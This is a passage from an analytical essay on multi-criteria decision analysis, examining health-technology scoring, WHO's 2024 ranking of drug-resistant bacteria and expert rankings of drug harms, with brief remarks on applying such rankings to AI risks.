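Adding drug C, which ranks last, moves B ahead of A because B is no longer the worst drug for survival and now scores halfway up that scale. This is a serious defect in the scoring method if companies can choose when to submit a weak product.

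Defenders answer that analysts should fix the scales in advance, as EVIDEM does, and make them wide enough for any treatment the agency is likely to see. Marsh and colleagues recommend this for models that agencies will reuse. Alternatively, analysts can reset the weights, as the invented agency had to when it stretched its deaths scale. Doubling the survival range raises survival's weight to 0.75, and A then beats B by 75 to 62.5. The analytic hierarchy process, which is still popular, gets weights and scores from comparisons between pairs, and it can also reverse rankings when an option is added.

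### What agencies did with it

Experts at meetings in Britain and the Netherlands rejected full scoring. Participants at NICE's 2012 meeting concluded that once a committee had settled on a plausible cost per QALY, the rest of its decision should stay deliberative, and most advised against weighting the other criteria. Participants at a Dutch meeting in 2015 also wanted discussion to remain part of the process. Baltussen and colleagues think bad practice helped cause these rejections, because only 10 of the 35 scoring studies they found reported any discussion of the results. This gave critics some reason to think MCDA meant obeying a formula.

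Lombardy, by contrast, had by 2014 successfully implemented a process for coverage decisions that combined EVIDEM with a standard European template for assessing health technologies, according to van Til and colleagues. Goetghebeur was a co-author, so this was not an independent verdict. Researchers elsewhere in Italy then took up MCDA for a while. *Multicriteria decision analysis in the Italian healthcare context* (Mercati, Vassallo and Donnaloja, 2026) identifies 19 published applications, 13 of them from 2017 to 2020 and only three from later years. It describes the use of MCDA as "progressively increasing", which its own count doesn't support. Published studies are an imperfect guide to what regional officials do, though, and they don't settle whether Lombardy still scores technologies as it did in 2014.

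Hungary has kept its scoring system for new medical devices, under rules that date from 2010. In November 2026, Dozsa, Cseh and colleagues presented interviews with officials and health economists in *Overview of Decision Making Process and Appraisal of New Medical Device Coverage*. Interviewees named the outdated scoring system as one of the main barriers, along with long delays, heavy paperwork and dependence on the budget. The researchers call decisions slow and non-transparent. One of them works for the device maker Medtronic, which has an interest in faster approval. The complaint about transparency still matters because transparency is one of the main arguments for scoring, yet an agency can use a points system without letting outsiders see how it reached a decision.

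For Thailand's universal benefit package, officials compared treatments on explicit criteria and then judged them by discussion, without calculating a total score. For the country's list of essential drugs, they used a multiplicative model, which seems sensible if a drug has to work before anything else about it matters.

German work stayed closer to research. Garattini and Padula (2018) mention two pilot projects, in depression and hepatitis C, that followed a proposal to use MCDA to find out what patients want from treatment. The pilots do not seem to have led to a routine score for coverage decisions. IQWiG, the German agency that assesses drugs, has also suggested using MCDA to add up the benefits of each treatment for a given disease, then comparing the total with the treatment's cost. This avoids scoring cost as a criterion. It also avoids comparing treatments for different diseases,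 such as an antidepressant and a liver drug, which is the harder problem for anyone setting priorities across a whole budget.

The case for scoring is stronger when an agency has more technologies to assess than its staff can handle. In 2012 and 2013, Colombia's agency had to assess hundreds of technologies with very few staff. It could not build detailed economic models for all of them, and a rough score was probably better than a queue or a series of private judgements.

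### Criteria without a deciding total

Baltussen and colleagues, a group of 23 specialists, some of whom helped write ISPOR's guidance, proposed a compromise. An agency should always list its criteria, set out the evidence on each in a table, and have a committee discuss it. They call this qualitative MCDA and consider it the minimum. The agency may add weights and scores, but the committee should be free to depart from the resulting ranking and should publish its reasons.

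Scoring can reduce some of the faults of discussion. Discussion takes time, the most confident or senior members may dominate, and few people can keep ten criteria in mind while comparing a dozen treatments. A committee may also treat severity as decisive at one meeting and barely mention it at another. Recording the reasons helps because members can look up how they handled a similar case. Outsiders can check the final step only through those records, because they can't recalculate the result of a discussion as they could a score.

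Discussing the scores may also change little. Of the ten scoring studies that reported a discussion, only three ended with a different ranking. Participants in the other seven may have agreed with the totals or deferred to them. Baltussen and colleagues recognise both possibilities, but the counts don't show which is right. An agency could test this by having one group discuss the evidence before seeing any totals and another group discuss it afterwards.

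They also describe a middle option, MCDA with decision rules, in which a few firm rules cover the most important trade-offs and the committee discusses the rest. The Dutch agency links the price it will accept to the severity of the disease, scored from 0 to 1.

| Burden of disease | Maximum cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | €20,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | €50,000 |
| Above 0.7 | €80,000 |

A treatment that costs €60,000 per QALY initially fails if the burden is 0.69 and passes if it is 0.71. The committee then considers whether anything else should change that result. This approach accounts for opportunity cost, provided the thresholds reflect it, and lets readers distinguish the rule's result from the committee's judgement. Baltussen and colleagues put NICE in the same category, although its approach is usually called structured deliberation.

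The compromise brings the two sides close to agreement. Campillo-Artero and colleagues suspect that much of the precision in combined scores is spurious, and that a committee may learn more from seeing each consideration separately. They call this a conjecture that should be tested, and it still needs testing because the 2019 review found 35 studies of full scoring, one of qualitative MCDA and none of MCDA with decision rules. Baltussen and colleagues know much more about the problems with full scoring than about how well the alternatives work.

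Work published since then shows continued interest but slow progress on method. In Italy, nine of the 19 studies used direct rating and six used the analytic hierarchy process, but only one used swing weighting, which ISPOR's guidance rates more highly. Patients took part in five of the studies. In *Developing the Iranian health insurance benefit optimization model* (2025), Iranian researchers chose decision rules for designing a basic insurance package. Mexico is at an earlier stage, and its health system still lacks a formal way of setting priorities. *OP35 Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Framework For Health Technology Prioritization In Mexico* (Gallegos-Rivero, Ortíz-Montaño and Pineda-López, 2025) describes a preliminary framework based on EVIDEM.

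Dissatisfaction with cost per QALY is easiest to understand for drugs that treat severe, rare diseases, because small numbers of patients tend to mean high prices and weak evidence. A 2026 literature review, *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs*, found 11 studies that suggested MCDA as an alternative. Two publications raised practical barriers, including how to choose the weights consistently and what score a drug should need for approval. Ontario's committee had faced the second problem 15 years earlier, when it got a value of 0.44 and didn't know how to act on it.

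## The World Health Organization's ranking of dangerous bacteria

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, used MCDA to score 24 kinds of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, whereas Ontario's committee scored one drug with nothing to compare it with. The WHO published its ranking to guide research funding. This is close to what people propose for AI, because in both cases the options are threats and the decision is which to work on.

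When WHO (2017) released the first Bacterial Priority Pathogens List, it warned that market forces alone would not produce the most urgently needed antibiotics in time. The second edition (WHO, 2024) is also meant to guide infection control and the monitoring of resistance. The list ranks bacteria by priority and not just by the size of the problem they cause, so a bacterium moves up if existing drugs work badly against it and few new ones are in development. But no criterion covers how likely a research programme is to succeed or what it would cost.

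### Rating the bacteria

WHO chose 23 advisers from 120 applicants, and the advisers decided which bacteria to rank. They dropped five entries from the 2017 list and added four. Each entry pairs a bacterium with a drug it resists, so a species can appear more than once. *E. coli*, for example, appears once for resistance to third-generation cephalosporins, which are widely used antibiotics, and again for resistance to carbapenems, which doctors often keep in reserve.

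WHO's team then gathered evidence on eight criteria, using sources described in *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024* (Sati, Carrara and colleagues, 2025). Death rates came mainly from systematic reviews, and figures on cases and disability from a global study of drug resistance. The team drew ten-year trends from 23 surveillance systems, with over 19 million samples from 137 countries. It also consulted 91 guidelines on treatment and prevention. Seven of the criteria have five levels, and the eighth, the drug pipeline, has three. The advisers settled the ratings on transmissibility, preventability, treatability and the pipeline, the four criteria that relied most on judgement.

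### Weights from imaginary bacteria

WHO invited 100 experts, including the 23 advisers, to take a survey in spring 2023, and 79 completed it. The survey used a method called PAPRIKA (Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives). In each question, experts saw two imaginary bacteria that differed on two criteria and chose which should come first for research into new antibiotics, rather than saying how important deaths are. In one sample question, the first bacterium kills 11–20% of patients, and new drugs against it are possible. The second kills over 30%, but new drugs are likely. They are otherwise identical.

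An expert who picks the second thinks the higher death rate matters more than the worse outlook for drugs. The step from 11–20% to over 30% must then be worth more points than the step from "likely" to "possible". Each answer adds a condition like this, and the software looks for point values that fit them all. It also skips questions that earlier answers have settled. If an expert ranks the step in deaths above the step in drug prospects, and the step in drug prospects above some rise in resistance, the software doesn't ask the expert to compare the step in deaths with the rise in resistance. The eight criteria allow 2,310 questions, and the median participant answered 43.

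PAPRIKA avoids the main fault in Ontario's weights, which came from rating importance in general, because every question states both ends of a change. It also makes it harder for experts to favour their own subject, because the questions don't name the bacteria and a typhoid researcher can't vote for typhoid. Participants in O'Brien and colleagues' survey could rate their own research areas. The protection is weaker for the advisers, who also rated the real bacteria and could probably recognise some of them.

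The table gives the average weights and shows how they apply to the bacteria that ranked first and last. The first is carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which causes pneumonia and bloodstream infections. The last is penicillin-resistant group B streptococci, which can cause severe infections in newborns. The points are calculated on the assumption that the steps between levels are equal.

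| Criterion | Weight | *K. pneumoniae* | Points | Group B streptococci | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatability | 20% | medium-low | 15 | medium-high | 5 |
| Share of patients who die | 15% | over 30% | 15 | 5–10% | 3.75 |
| Trend in resistance | 12% | rising in 3 or more regions | 12 | rising in 2 regions | 9 |
| Preventability | 12% | medium-low | 9 | medium-high | 3 |
| Cases per million people | 11% | 1,001–5,000 | 5.5 | under 100 | 0 |
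| Disability | 11% | medium | 5.5 | low | 0 |
| Transmissibility | 11% | medium-high | 8.25 | low | 0 |
| New drugs in the pipeline | 8% | unlikely | 8 | possible | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **78.25** | | **24.75** |

The published totals are 84% and 28%, presumably because the experts' answers implied uneven steps. The same rough calculation still reproduces WHO's order for all 23 bacteria other than tuberculosis, except that three pairs of neighbours swap places. Nobody outside government could do this for the British risk register. Repeating the WHO calculation also reveals an apparent slip, because WHO rates *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a hospital bacterium, medium-high for transmissibility in one table of its report and low-medium in another. The difference changes the bacterium's total by 5.5 points, though it ranks near the top either way.

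The weights have more effect here than they did in Ontario. With equal weights, *Shigella*, a cause of severe diarrhoea, would rise from eighth place to a tie for third. It actually ranks lower because treatability is weighted heavily and existing drugs still work fairly well against it.

The additive model is harder to defend for deaths. It adds points for the share of patients who die to points for the number of cases, but the number of deaths is the product of the two. WHO's figures can't be multiplied reliably, though. Cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* is in the bands for 11–20% mortality and over 10,000 cases per million people, which would mean more than 8 million deaths a year worldwide. WHO links only about 5 million deaths in 2019 to all resistant bacteria combined. The mortality studies followed patients in hospital or for 30 days, while the case counts presumably include many milder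 infections.

### Three groups instead of 24 ranks

WHO rated the top quarter of the bacteria as critical priority, the middle half as high and the bottom quarter as medium. Grouping them is a sensible way to avoid false precision. Drug-resistant typhoid scored 71% or 72% (Sati and colleagues give both), *Shigella* 70% and vancomycin-resistant *Enterococcus faecium* 69%. All three are high priority, so funders have no reason to focus on a one-point difference.

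The boundaries between groups are still precise, though, and typhoid came seventh, just outside the critical group. Dividing the list into quarters also makes a bacterium's label depend on what else is on the list. If the advisers had added four bacteria that scored below typhoid, the top quarter would have grown from six places to seven and typhoid would have become critical. By the rough calculation above, the gap at the critical boundary is under 3 points, while the widest gap in the ranking, about 12 points, falls in the middle of the high group.

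WHO then merged related bacteria and gave each merged entry the rank of its highest member. This step departs much further from the scores. Cephalosporin-resistant *Morganella* came second from bottom but is in the critical group because it belongs to the same order as *E. coli*. A company developing a drug for *Morganella* alone could truthfully say it was working on a critical priority.

The advisers made an exception for tuberculosis. WHO first assessed it separately because it progresses slowly and patients take several drugs for months. The advisers later asked for a score on the common criteria, and staff adapted some of the rules to produce one. WHO records that the advisers did not unanimously support the approach or all of the resulting ratings. WHO placed tuberculosis in the critical group based on both assessments. Outsiders can't recalculate that decision, but they can see that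 it involved judgement.

### How stable the ranking is

Experts from poorer countries gave treatability a weight of 17%, compared with 21% for the whole group, and gave the number of cases more weight (14%, compared with 11%). Sati and colleagues recomputed the ranking by region, income level and profession and found no substantial changes. This is reassuring, but only 15 participants came from low-income or lower-middle-income countries, compared with 46 from high-income ones.

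The survey also repeated two questions to check whether participants answered consistently. Both answers matched for 63% of participants, and neither did for 14%. Leaving out the least consistent participants did not significantly change the ranking.

Sati and colleagues also report agreement of 0.9 between the experts' rankings, where 1 is perfect. The software produced these rankings by applying each expert's weights to the same set of ratings; the experts never ranked the real bacteria themselves. A bacterium rated among the worst on most criteria comes near the top under almost any weights, so the high agreement is weak evidence that the experts agree about which bacteria matter most. None of these checks tested whether a second panel would have given the bacteria the same ratings.

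The 2017 and 2024 lists are hard to compare because WHO changed the criteria between them. It cut the number of criteria from ten to eight and added measures of new cases and disability, which give more weight to common infections that kill few patients. *Shigella* rose from medium to high priority. Sati and colleagues attribute this to its large burden and growing resistance, but the new criteria may also have contributed. Scoring the old data with the new criteria would have separated changes in the threat from changes in the method.

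Carbapenem-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which mostly threatens hospital patients, dropped from critical to high partly because resistance had fallen in at least one of WHO's six regions. Under the rules, a bacterium gets the lowest rating for trend if resistance falls in one region and rises in none. On the rough calculation, a rise in a single region would have kept the bacterium in the critical group.

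### Missing data and missing bacteria

WHO had the least evidence for many of the places where resistant infections do the most harm. Of the 137 countries with data on resistance, 43 were in WHO's European region and only 10 in its South-East Asia region. WHO searched for death rates only in English-language reviews. It found no recent reviews for typhoid, *Shigella* or several other infections that people catch outside hospital, so it used older figures for these.

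Veltcheva, Moreno-Manjón and colleagues (2025), in *Open letter*, argue that gaps like these may have pushed some bacteria down the list, and that scarce data should lead to better monitoring rather than a lower rank. They object most to the removal of *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, and *Helicobacter pylori*, which can cause stomach cancer. In Britain, the share of *Campylobacter* resistant to one important class of antibiotics rose from 5% in 1998 to 45% in 2018. WHO said it based both removals on "evidence and expert consensus".

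Some of the letter's signatories study *Campylobacter* and so have a stake in the outcome, but their complaint about procedure is right. WHO published ratings for the bacteria it kept but not for the five it removed, so nobody can see where those five would have ranked. It could have scored all 29 before cutting the list. OpenAI's framework has the same weakness.

Other bodies set different priorities. According to *Analysis of the Clinical Pipeline of Treatments for Drug-Resistant Bacterial Infections*, the US government's list mostly overlaps with WHO's first list, but the US government rates *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes gut infections, as an urgent threat, while WHO's list doesn't include it.

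### Did the money follow?

AMR.Solutions' *The global funding pipeline 2017-2023* (2026) summarises a review of $2.5 billion that 130 public and charitable funders spent on antibacterial research. It concludes that the money generally followed WHO's priorities. For example, 40% went to Gram-negative bacteria, the class that includes *E. coli* and most of the other critical entries. But this is weak evidence that the list caused the spending, because funders and WHO consult many of the same experts and might have chosen the same targets anyway. The spending also came before the 2024 edition, so only the first edition could have influenced it.

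The list's influence is clearest at the AMR Action Fund, which invests in later-stage trials. Its charter favours treatments for bacteria that WHO, the US government or another public health body has prioritised. A company can qualify whether its target is in WHO's critical or high group. WHO's least documented decision, which bacteria to list, may therefore affect investment more than which group it puts them in, unless another body lists them.

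A list can change how funding is divided without increasing the total. Annual funding peaked at $445 million in 2020 and had fallen to $363 million by 2023.

The list shows little sign of having affected the supply of drugs. Sati and colleagues count 13 new antibiotics for listed bacteria since 2017, but Majewska puts the average length of clinical trials alone at 10 to 12 years, so most of these drugs must have been well into development before the list existed. Beyer and Paulin (2020), in *Priority pathogens and the antibiotic pipeline*, counted 32 antibiotics in trials against listed bacteria in 2019. CIDRAP's *Report highlights progress in efforts to incentivize antibiotic R&D* later gave the same number. An industry review cited in *Considerations for prioritising clinical research using bacteriophage* found only one candidate in final-stage trials across the four critical entries.

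Financial incentives have better evidence behind them. Zhao estimates that final-stage trials increased by about 85% after the GAIN Act, a 2012 US law that gives makers of certain antibiotics longer protection from competitors. Majewska also finds that extra funding and longer protection encouraged investment. Studies of the bacteria list would have to separate its influence from that of these incentives.

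The closest study to a direct test is *Can International Organizations Shape Scientific Development?* (Ge and Cheng, 2024), which compared diseases before and after WHO published a different list, its priorities for vaccines. In the preliminary results, a higher priority may have increased research funding but discouraged clinical trials. The vaccine list gives companies a stronger commercial incentive than the bacteria list, because a vaccine must be on it to be eligible for purchase by United Nations agencies. If even that list has mixed effects, a ranking of AI risks that offers no financial incentive will probably have less effect.

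### Which AI risks have comparable data

WHO could score bacteria because hospitals count infections and deaths, laboratories have tested for resistance for years, and a species stays the same from one edition of the list to the next. AI risks vary a lot in how closely they meet these conditions.

| What WHO had | Closest AI risks | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measured harm | fraud and cyberattacks, where victims report losses | loss of control and AI-assisted biological weapons |
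| Ten-year trends | reported attacks, though AI's part in them is recent and often unknown | nearly everything else, apart from tests of what models can do |
| Separate, stable options | narrow harms, such as voice-cloning fraud | broad categories, such as "dangerous capabilities", which overlaps with weapons |
| Known treatments and a list of coming ones | cyberattacks, where defenders have established methods | manipulation and loss of control |

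Cyberattacks come closest, but a count of them includes attacks that were possible without AI. For loss of control, the incidents with AI agents in summer 2026 are useful as near misses but too few and too varied to give a rate. Tests of AI models can show a trend in ability, but a model that becomes twice as good at hacking doesn't necessarily cause twice the damage.

The weighting survey can be run without any of this data. Experts could choose between an imaginary AI risk that might kill 10,000 people with a month's warning and one that might kill 1,000 with no warning, without knowing which real risks match those descriptions. A body that ranks AI risks could therefore collect and publish its weights before anyone agreed on the facts. The ratings would remain the weak point. On WHO's scale, moving one bacterium from the lowest death rate to the highest adds 15 points, more than the difference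 between first place and seventh, and experts could disagree in good faith by that much about many AI risks.

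## The British ranking of drug harms

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act ranks illegal drugs in classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for class A. It leaves out alcohol and tobacco. In *Drug harms in the UK*, Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) used MCDA to rank 20 drugs by harm, and alcohol came first, ahead of heroin and crack cocaine.

David Nutt, who studies how drugs affect the brain, chaired the government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs until the home secretary dismissed him in October 2009. He then founded a private body, the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, with money from a hedge fund manager. Its members scored the drugs on criteria that the government's council had defined.

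### A day of scoring

The committee members and two invited specialists met for one day. Nine of their 16 criteria cover harm to the person taking the drug, such as death, dependence and job loss. The other seven cover harm to other people, including crime, injury, family breakdown and economic cost. On each criterion, they gave the most harmful drug 100 points and scored the rest in proportion, so 50 meant half as harmful and 0 meant no harm.

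Scoring 20 drugs on 16 criteria requires 320 scores. An eight-hour day would allow 90 seconds for each, with no time left to discuss weights. Van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues repeated the exercise with European experts, and they acknowledge in *European rating of drug harms* (2015) that hard evidence is lacking for most drugs on most of the criteria. Many of the scores are therefore informed guesses, even where the question is purely factual.

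The panel set the weights by swing weighting, comparing the harm of the worst drug on one criterion with that of the worst drug on another. Harm to others received 54% of the total weight. The first three columns of figures below are the published results, and the last two are recalculated from them.

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total | Total if harm to others had 30% of the weight | Total if it had 10% |
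|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 | 65 | 60 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 | 64 | 71 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 | 66 | 76 |

Alcohol ranks first as long as harm to others has more than about 31% of the weight. Below that, crack overtakes it. Alcohol's first place is fairly robust, because a critic who accepts the scores can dispute it only by arguing that harm to others should count for less than a third of the total.

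The result is less robust to a change in the whole method. Alcohol came fifth in a ranking that Nutt and other colleagues published in 2007, which used nine criteria. According to *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* (2018), the 2010 version was the first to weight the criteria by importance. British drinking can't have changed enough in three years to explain alcohol's move from fifth to first.

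### Deaths against burglaries

How many people heroin kills is a factual question, even if the answer is uncertain. How many burglaries are as bad as one death is a question of values. The weights are supposed to hold the values, and van Amsterdam and colleagues published the British and European ones side by side. These are seven of the 16:

| Criterion | British weight | European weight |
|---|---|---|
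| Economic cost | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| Injury to others | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| Crime | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| Harm to families | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| Deaths related to use, such as from lung cancer | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Dependence | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Deaths from the drug itself, such as overdoses | 5.1% | 7.3% |

The British panel gave the two kinds of death combined 11.5% of the weight, less than it gave economic cost alone. The European panel judged alcohol's harm to families to be four times as serious as the crime caused by heroin, while the British panel judged it slightly less serious than that crime. A burglary victim and the child of an alcoholic might reasonably disagree about this without either making a factual mistake.

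The two panels may also have disagreed about the facts, because a swing weight depends partly on how much harm the worst drug does. Suppose a panel thinks heroin causes 100,000 burglaries a year and the deadliest drug kills 1,000 people, and it gives crime twice the weight of deaths. One death then counts the same as 50 burglaries. If the panel lowers its burglary estimate to 50,000, it should give the two criteria equal weight, although its values haven't changed. The European panel may have given crime a low weight because it thought drugs caused less crime across Europe, or because it cared less about crime, and the published figure of 2.9% doesn't show which.

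*US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (2026) reports the first American version of the exercise. In it, Broman, Davis and colleagues write that MCDA separates facts from value judgements. The separation would be more complete if panels published both parts of each weight, for example the estimated number of burglaries and how many burglaries count the same as one death.

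The criteria also overlap. In the American definitions, which closely follow the British ones, economic cost includes health care, police, prisons and crime, so heroin gets points for crime and again for what the crime costs.

### Who should choose the weights

Drug researchers know more than most people about how heroin kills, but they have no special knowledge of whether a broken family is worse than a burglary. In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) argue that the public can't simply delegate a combined ranking to scientists, because the scientists' values may not match the electorate's. Under British official guidance on MCDA, the people responsible for the decision set the weights. For drug laws, those people are ministers and Parliament, who took no part in the workshop.

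One defence of the panel's weights is that they are published, so anyone can replace them with others and see what changes. Ministers also weigh deaths against crime when they classify a drug, but they don't publish their weights. This defence justifies treating the panel's weights as a proposal for other people to argue with, but not as an expert finding, and a headline total of 72 looks much more like a finding.

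Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that data cannot provide weights, and in 2015 they suggested a public consultation where different groups could express their views. Broman and colleagues suggested nearly the same thing in 2026, so there seems to have been little progress in between.

In a German project, reported in *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* (Bonnet, Specka and colleagues, 2022), one group of drug users rated the harms and a second group weighted five kinds of harm. Heroin, cocaine and amphetamines ranked as the most harmful, and alcohol ranked fifth. People who use drugs aren't neutral either, but they have experienced some of the harms themselves.

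The choice of criteria also involves values. The New Zealand researchers added spiritual harm and harm passed between generations to reflect a Māori worldview, according to the New Zealand Drug Foundation's *Drug harm ranking study reveals alcohol, methamphetamine are most harmful in NZ*. The American panel added withdrawal and legal consequences. None of these rankings counts benefits such as pleasure, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. Caulkins and colleagues point out that alcohol is legal partly because people enjoy it, and that officials ignore the pleasure people get from other drugs.

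### Harm per user and total harm

Caulkins and colleagues thought the British scores had a more basic fault, which was that they mixed totals with per-person figures. The panel judged harm to users per person, but it judged most harm to others for the country as a whole, so those scores depended on how many people took the drug.

Their example compares tobacco with GHB, a sedative some people take at parties. Each scored 37 for harm per user, before weighting. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users, so by the panel's judgement smoking should do about 170 times as much harm to users in total. In the ranking, tobacco got 26 points overall and GHB got 19.

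The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *2023 Illicit Drug Harm Index* (2024) separates the two quantities. It estimates that a kilogram of methamphetamine causes just over NZ$1 million of harm and a kilogram of cannabis about NZ$16,000. Cannabis still causes more harm in total, NZ$984 million compared with NZ$865 million, because people consume far more of it. Which drug is more harmful therefore depends on the measure, and which measure is useful depends on the decision. Harm per user is relevant to somebody considering trying a drug, and perhaps to the penalty for possessing it, while total harm is relevant to a health minister dividing a budget.

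Bonomo, Norman and colleagues (2019) responded to this criticism in *The Australian drug harms ranking study* with a second ranking, in which they multiplied harm to users by the share of Australians who used each drug.

| Drug | Place in the main ranking | Place after adjusting for number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 1 | 1 |
| Crystal methamphetamine | 2 | 3 |
| Heroin | 3 | 5 |
| Fentanyls (very strong synthetic opioids) | 4 | 17 |
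| Cigarettes | 5 | 2 |
| Cannabis | 13 | 4 |

The adjustment moves fentanyls and cannabis much further than any plausible change of weights would. It also reflects drug use at only one point in time. Fentanyls dropped to 17th place because few Australians used them, and a government that planned only from the adjusted ranking would notice them after the deaths had begun. Bonomo and colleagues still recommended preparing for a rise in use because fentanyls are so lethal.

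The panels may not have meant the same thing by harm to users. The Australian definition explicitly excludes the number of users. Some American participants suggested scoring the harm to each person and the number of people separately. Lawrence Phillips, who ran the workshop and had co-written the British study, told them that earlier panels had considered both together. That contradicts the Australian definition and Caulkins and colleagues' account of the British one. Whether the score includes the number of users could move a drug by a dozen places in the ranking.

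### From a rank to a law

Caulkins and colleagues also argued that a government couldn't decide which drugs to ban from a harm ranking alone, even a perfect one, because it has to compare policies, such as banning cocaine and allowing it. If a genie offered to make one drug's harms disappear, the government should choose the most harmful drug. But a ban doesn't make a drug's harms disappear, and it creates harms of its own.

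Suppose drug A does 1,000 units of harm a year while it is legal. A ban would cut that by 30% but add 400 units through smuggling and prison, so the total would rise to 1,100. Drug B, which few people use, does 200 units. A ban would cut that by 70% and add only 50, so the total would fall to 110. Drug A is five times as harmful, but only the ban on drug B would reduce total harm.

Current law also affects the scores. Crime, prison sentences and pollution from illegal laboratories count as harms of a drug, though some of them would disappear if the drug were legal. Alcohol, by contrast, does so much harm partly because it is legal and popular. Its first place therefore doesn't imply that Parliament should ban it or legalise every drug ranked lower.

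The effect of banning one drug can also depend on whether another is legal. If the government banned only the drugs that scored more than 40, for example, crack would be illegal and powder cocaine, which scored 27, would be legal. But people can easily make crack from powder cocaine, so the ban on crack would achieve little.

Adding the scores is misleading here, as it is with the severity of a disease, because dependence matters only if the drug does some other harm. On the British weights, a harmless substance that people could not give up would still score 5.7 points. Caulkins and colleagues compare such a substance to water. Arsenic is at the other extreme because it is deadly but nobody wants to take it, whereas the worst drugs are both dangerous and appealing.

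They suggested publishing a table of harms without a total. Each drug would have at least two rows, one for its harms under current law and one for its projected harms under a different law. This would bring politicians closer to the decision they face. But the second row is a forecast, and experts who had 90 seconds to judge a drug's present harm would struggle to predict its harm under a hypothetical law.

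In a reply reported by Medical Xpress (2011), Nutt accepted that the harm-ranking model was imperfect but called it "good enough to be useful", and said that every decision to classify a drug already reduces its harms to one point on a scale. Van Amsterdam and colleagues later added that including benefits, legal status and interactions between drugs would improve the analysis but be very hard. Caulkins and colleagues were not persuaded and repeated their objections.

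Nutt's reply works well for comparisons among illegal drugs. In a 2009 lecture, presented in the Transnational Institute's *Estimating drug harms*, he said that the Misuse of Drugs Act was meant to classify drugs by relative harm and to reclassify them as the evidence changed. If class A is supposed to contain the most harmful drugs, a harm ranking is a fair test of whether it does. The reply is weaker for alcohol, because alcohol's place in the ranking doesn't show whether a ban, a higher tax or shorter opening hours would reduce the harm.

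The American comparison with the law needs similar care, because US drug schedules also depend on whether a drug has an accepted medical use. Broman and colleagues gave each drug 0 to 5 points for how strictly federal law controls it, and found a correlation of −0.26 with their harm scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They conclude that policy contradicts expert opinion, but even perfectly informed officials wouldn't produce a list that matched a ranking by harm alone. Fentanyl, for example, scored highest for harm but is in the second-strictest schedule, and hospitals use it every day.

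### How closely other panels agree

| Panel | Most harmful drugs, in order | Alcohol's place | Role of the British researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2010 | alcohol, heroin, crack | 1 | ran the study |
| Europe, 2015 | alcohol, heroin, crack | 1 | Nutt and Phillips guided the experts |
| Australia, 2019 | alcohol, crystal methamphetamine, heroin | 1 | Nutt was one of three facilitators |
| New Zealand, 2023 | alcohol, methamphetamine, synthetic cannabinoids | 1 | Nutt was a co-author |
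| US, 2026 | fentanyl, methamphetamine, crack | 5 | Phillips ran the workshop |

The British and European totals had a correlation of 0.99. The American totals correlated at 0.87 with the British, 0.85 with the European, 0.89 with the Australian and 0.72 with the New Zealand totals. Broman and colleagues say these high correlations are evidence that the findings, which now draw on more than 100 experts, are valid.

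High correlations between panels can hide important differences. Every panel puts heroin near the top and magic mushrooms near the bottom, and agreement on these extremes raises the correlation. The American and British totals have a correlation of 0.87, even though alcohol came first in the British ranking and fifth in the American one. That difference may be real, since fentanyl has killed very large numbers of Americans and wasn't on the British list.

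The panels also weren't independent. Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* that one senior author, Nutt, took part in the 2007 study and in the British, European, Australian and New Zealand rankings that followed. They think this probably contributed to the consistency. In Europe and Australia, the facilitators didn't score any drugs, but they explained the criteria and led the discussion. The two other facilitators of the Australian workshop are also co-authors of *The New Zealand drug harms ranking study* (Crossin, Cleland and colleagues, 2023).

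The European scores are suspiciously close to the British ones. Only 27 of the 320 differed. (Van Amsterdam and colleagues give this as 6.4%, but it is 8.4%.) All 80 scores on the four criteria for death and physical damage were identical. Two groups of experts working separately on a 100-point scale would be very unlikely to agree so exactly, however good their evidence. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that nobody briefed the experts on the British scores beforehand, but two of the 40 had sat on the British panel and the scores had been public for years. Whatever the explanation, the near-perfect correlation does not independently confirm the British scores.

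A German survey is a better test because it used a questionnaire and a different set of criteria. In *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* (Bonnet, Specka and colleagues, 2020), 101 addiction specialists ranked crack, methamphetamine and heroin as the three most harmful drugs and alcohol as the fourth. The rank correlation with the European study was 0.73. So specialists outside the original group broadly agree about which drugs are dangerous, but they don't rank alcohol as the most harmful.

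Näslund and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate 28 substances, and its ratings were closer to the expert panels' than those of 110 Swedish medical students were. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence that ChatGPT's answers are more valid, and suggest that it may be drawing on published expert assessments, including these rankings. Human experts also do this to some extent, since they read the same journals. Agreement among the panels shows that the procedure gives similar results when similar people repeat it, but not that 54% was the right weight for harm to others, because a shared assumption would produce the same agreement.

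### What the government did

Nutt lost his post before the 2010 ranking existed. In a 2009 lecture, he used the earlier version and criticised how rarely drugs had moved between classes, especially downwards. The government had moved cannabis from class C back to class B that January, against the council's advice. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed Nutt, saying he couldn't both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Johnson was objecting to Nutt's conduct, and the objection would have applied even if every score had been correct.

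The government did not adopt the new ranking either. LSD and magic mushrooms were among the three lowest-ranked drugs, and both remain in class A with heroin and crack. Cannabis is still in class B. Stevens and Measham describe British drug policy as a ratchet, in which research can lead to tougher laws but not to more lenient ones. If they are right, better scores and weights would have done little to change the classification of any drug the panel ranked below its legal class.

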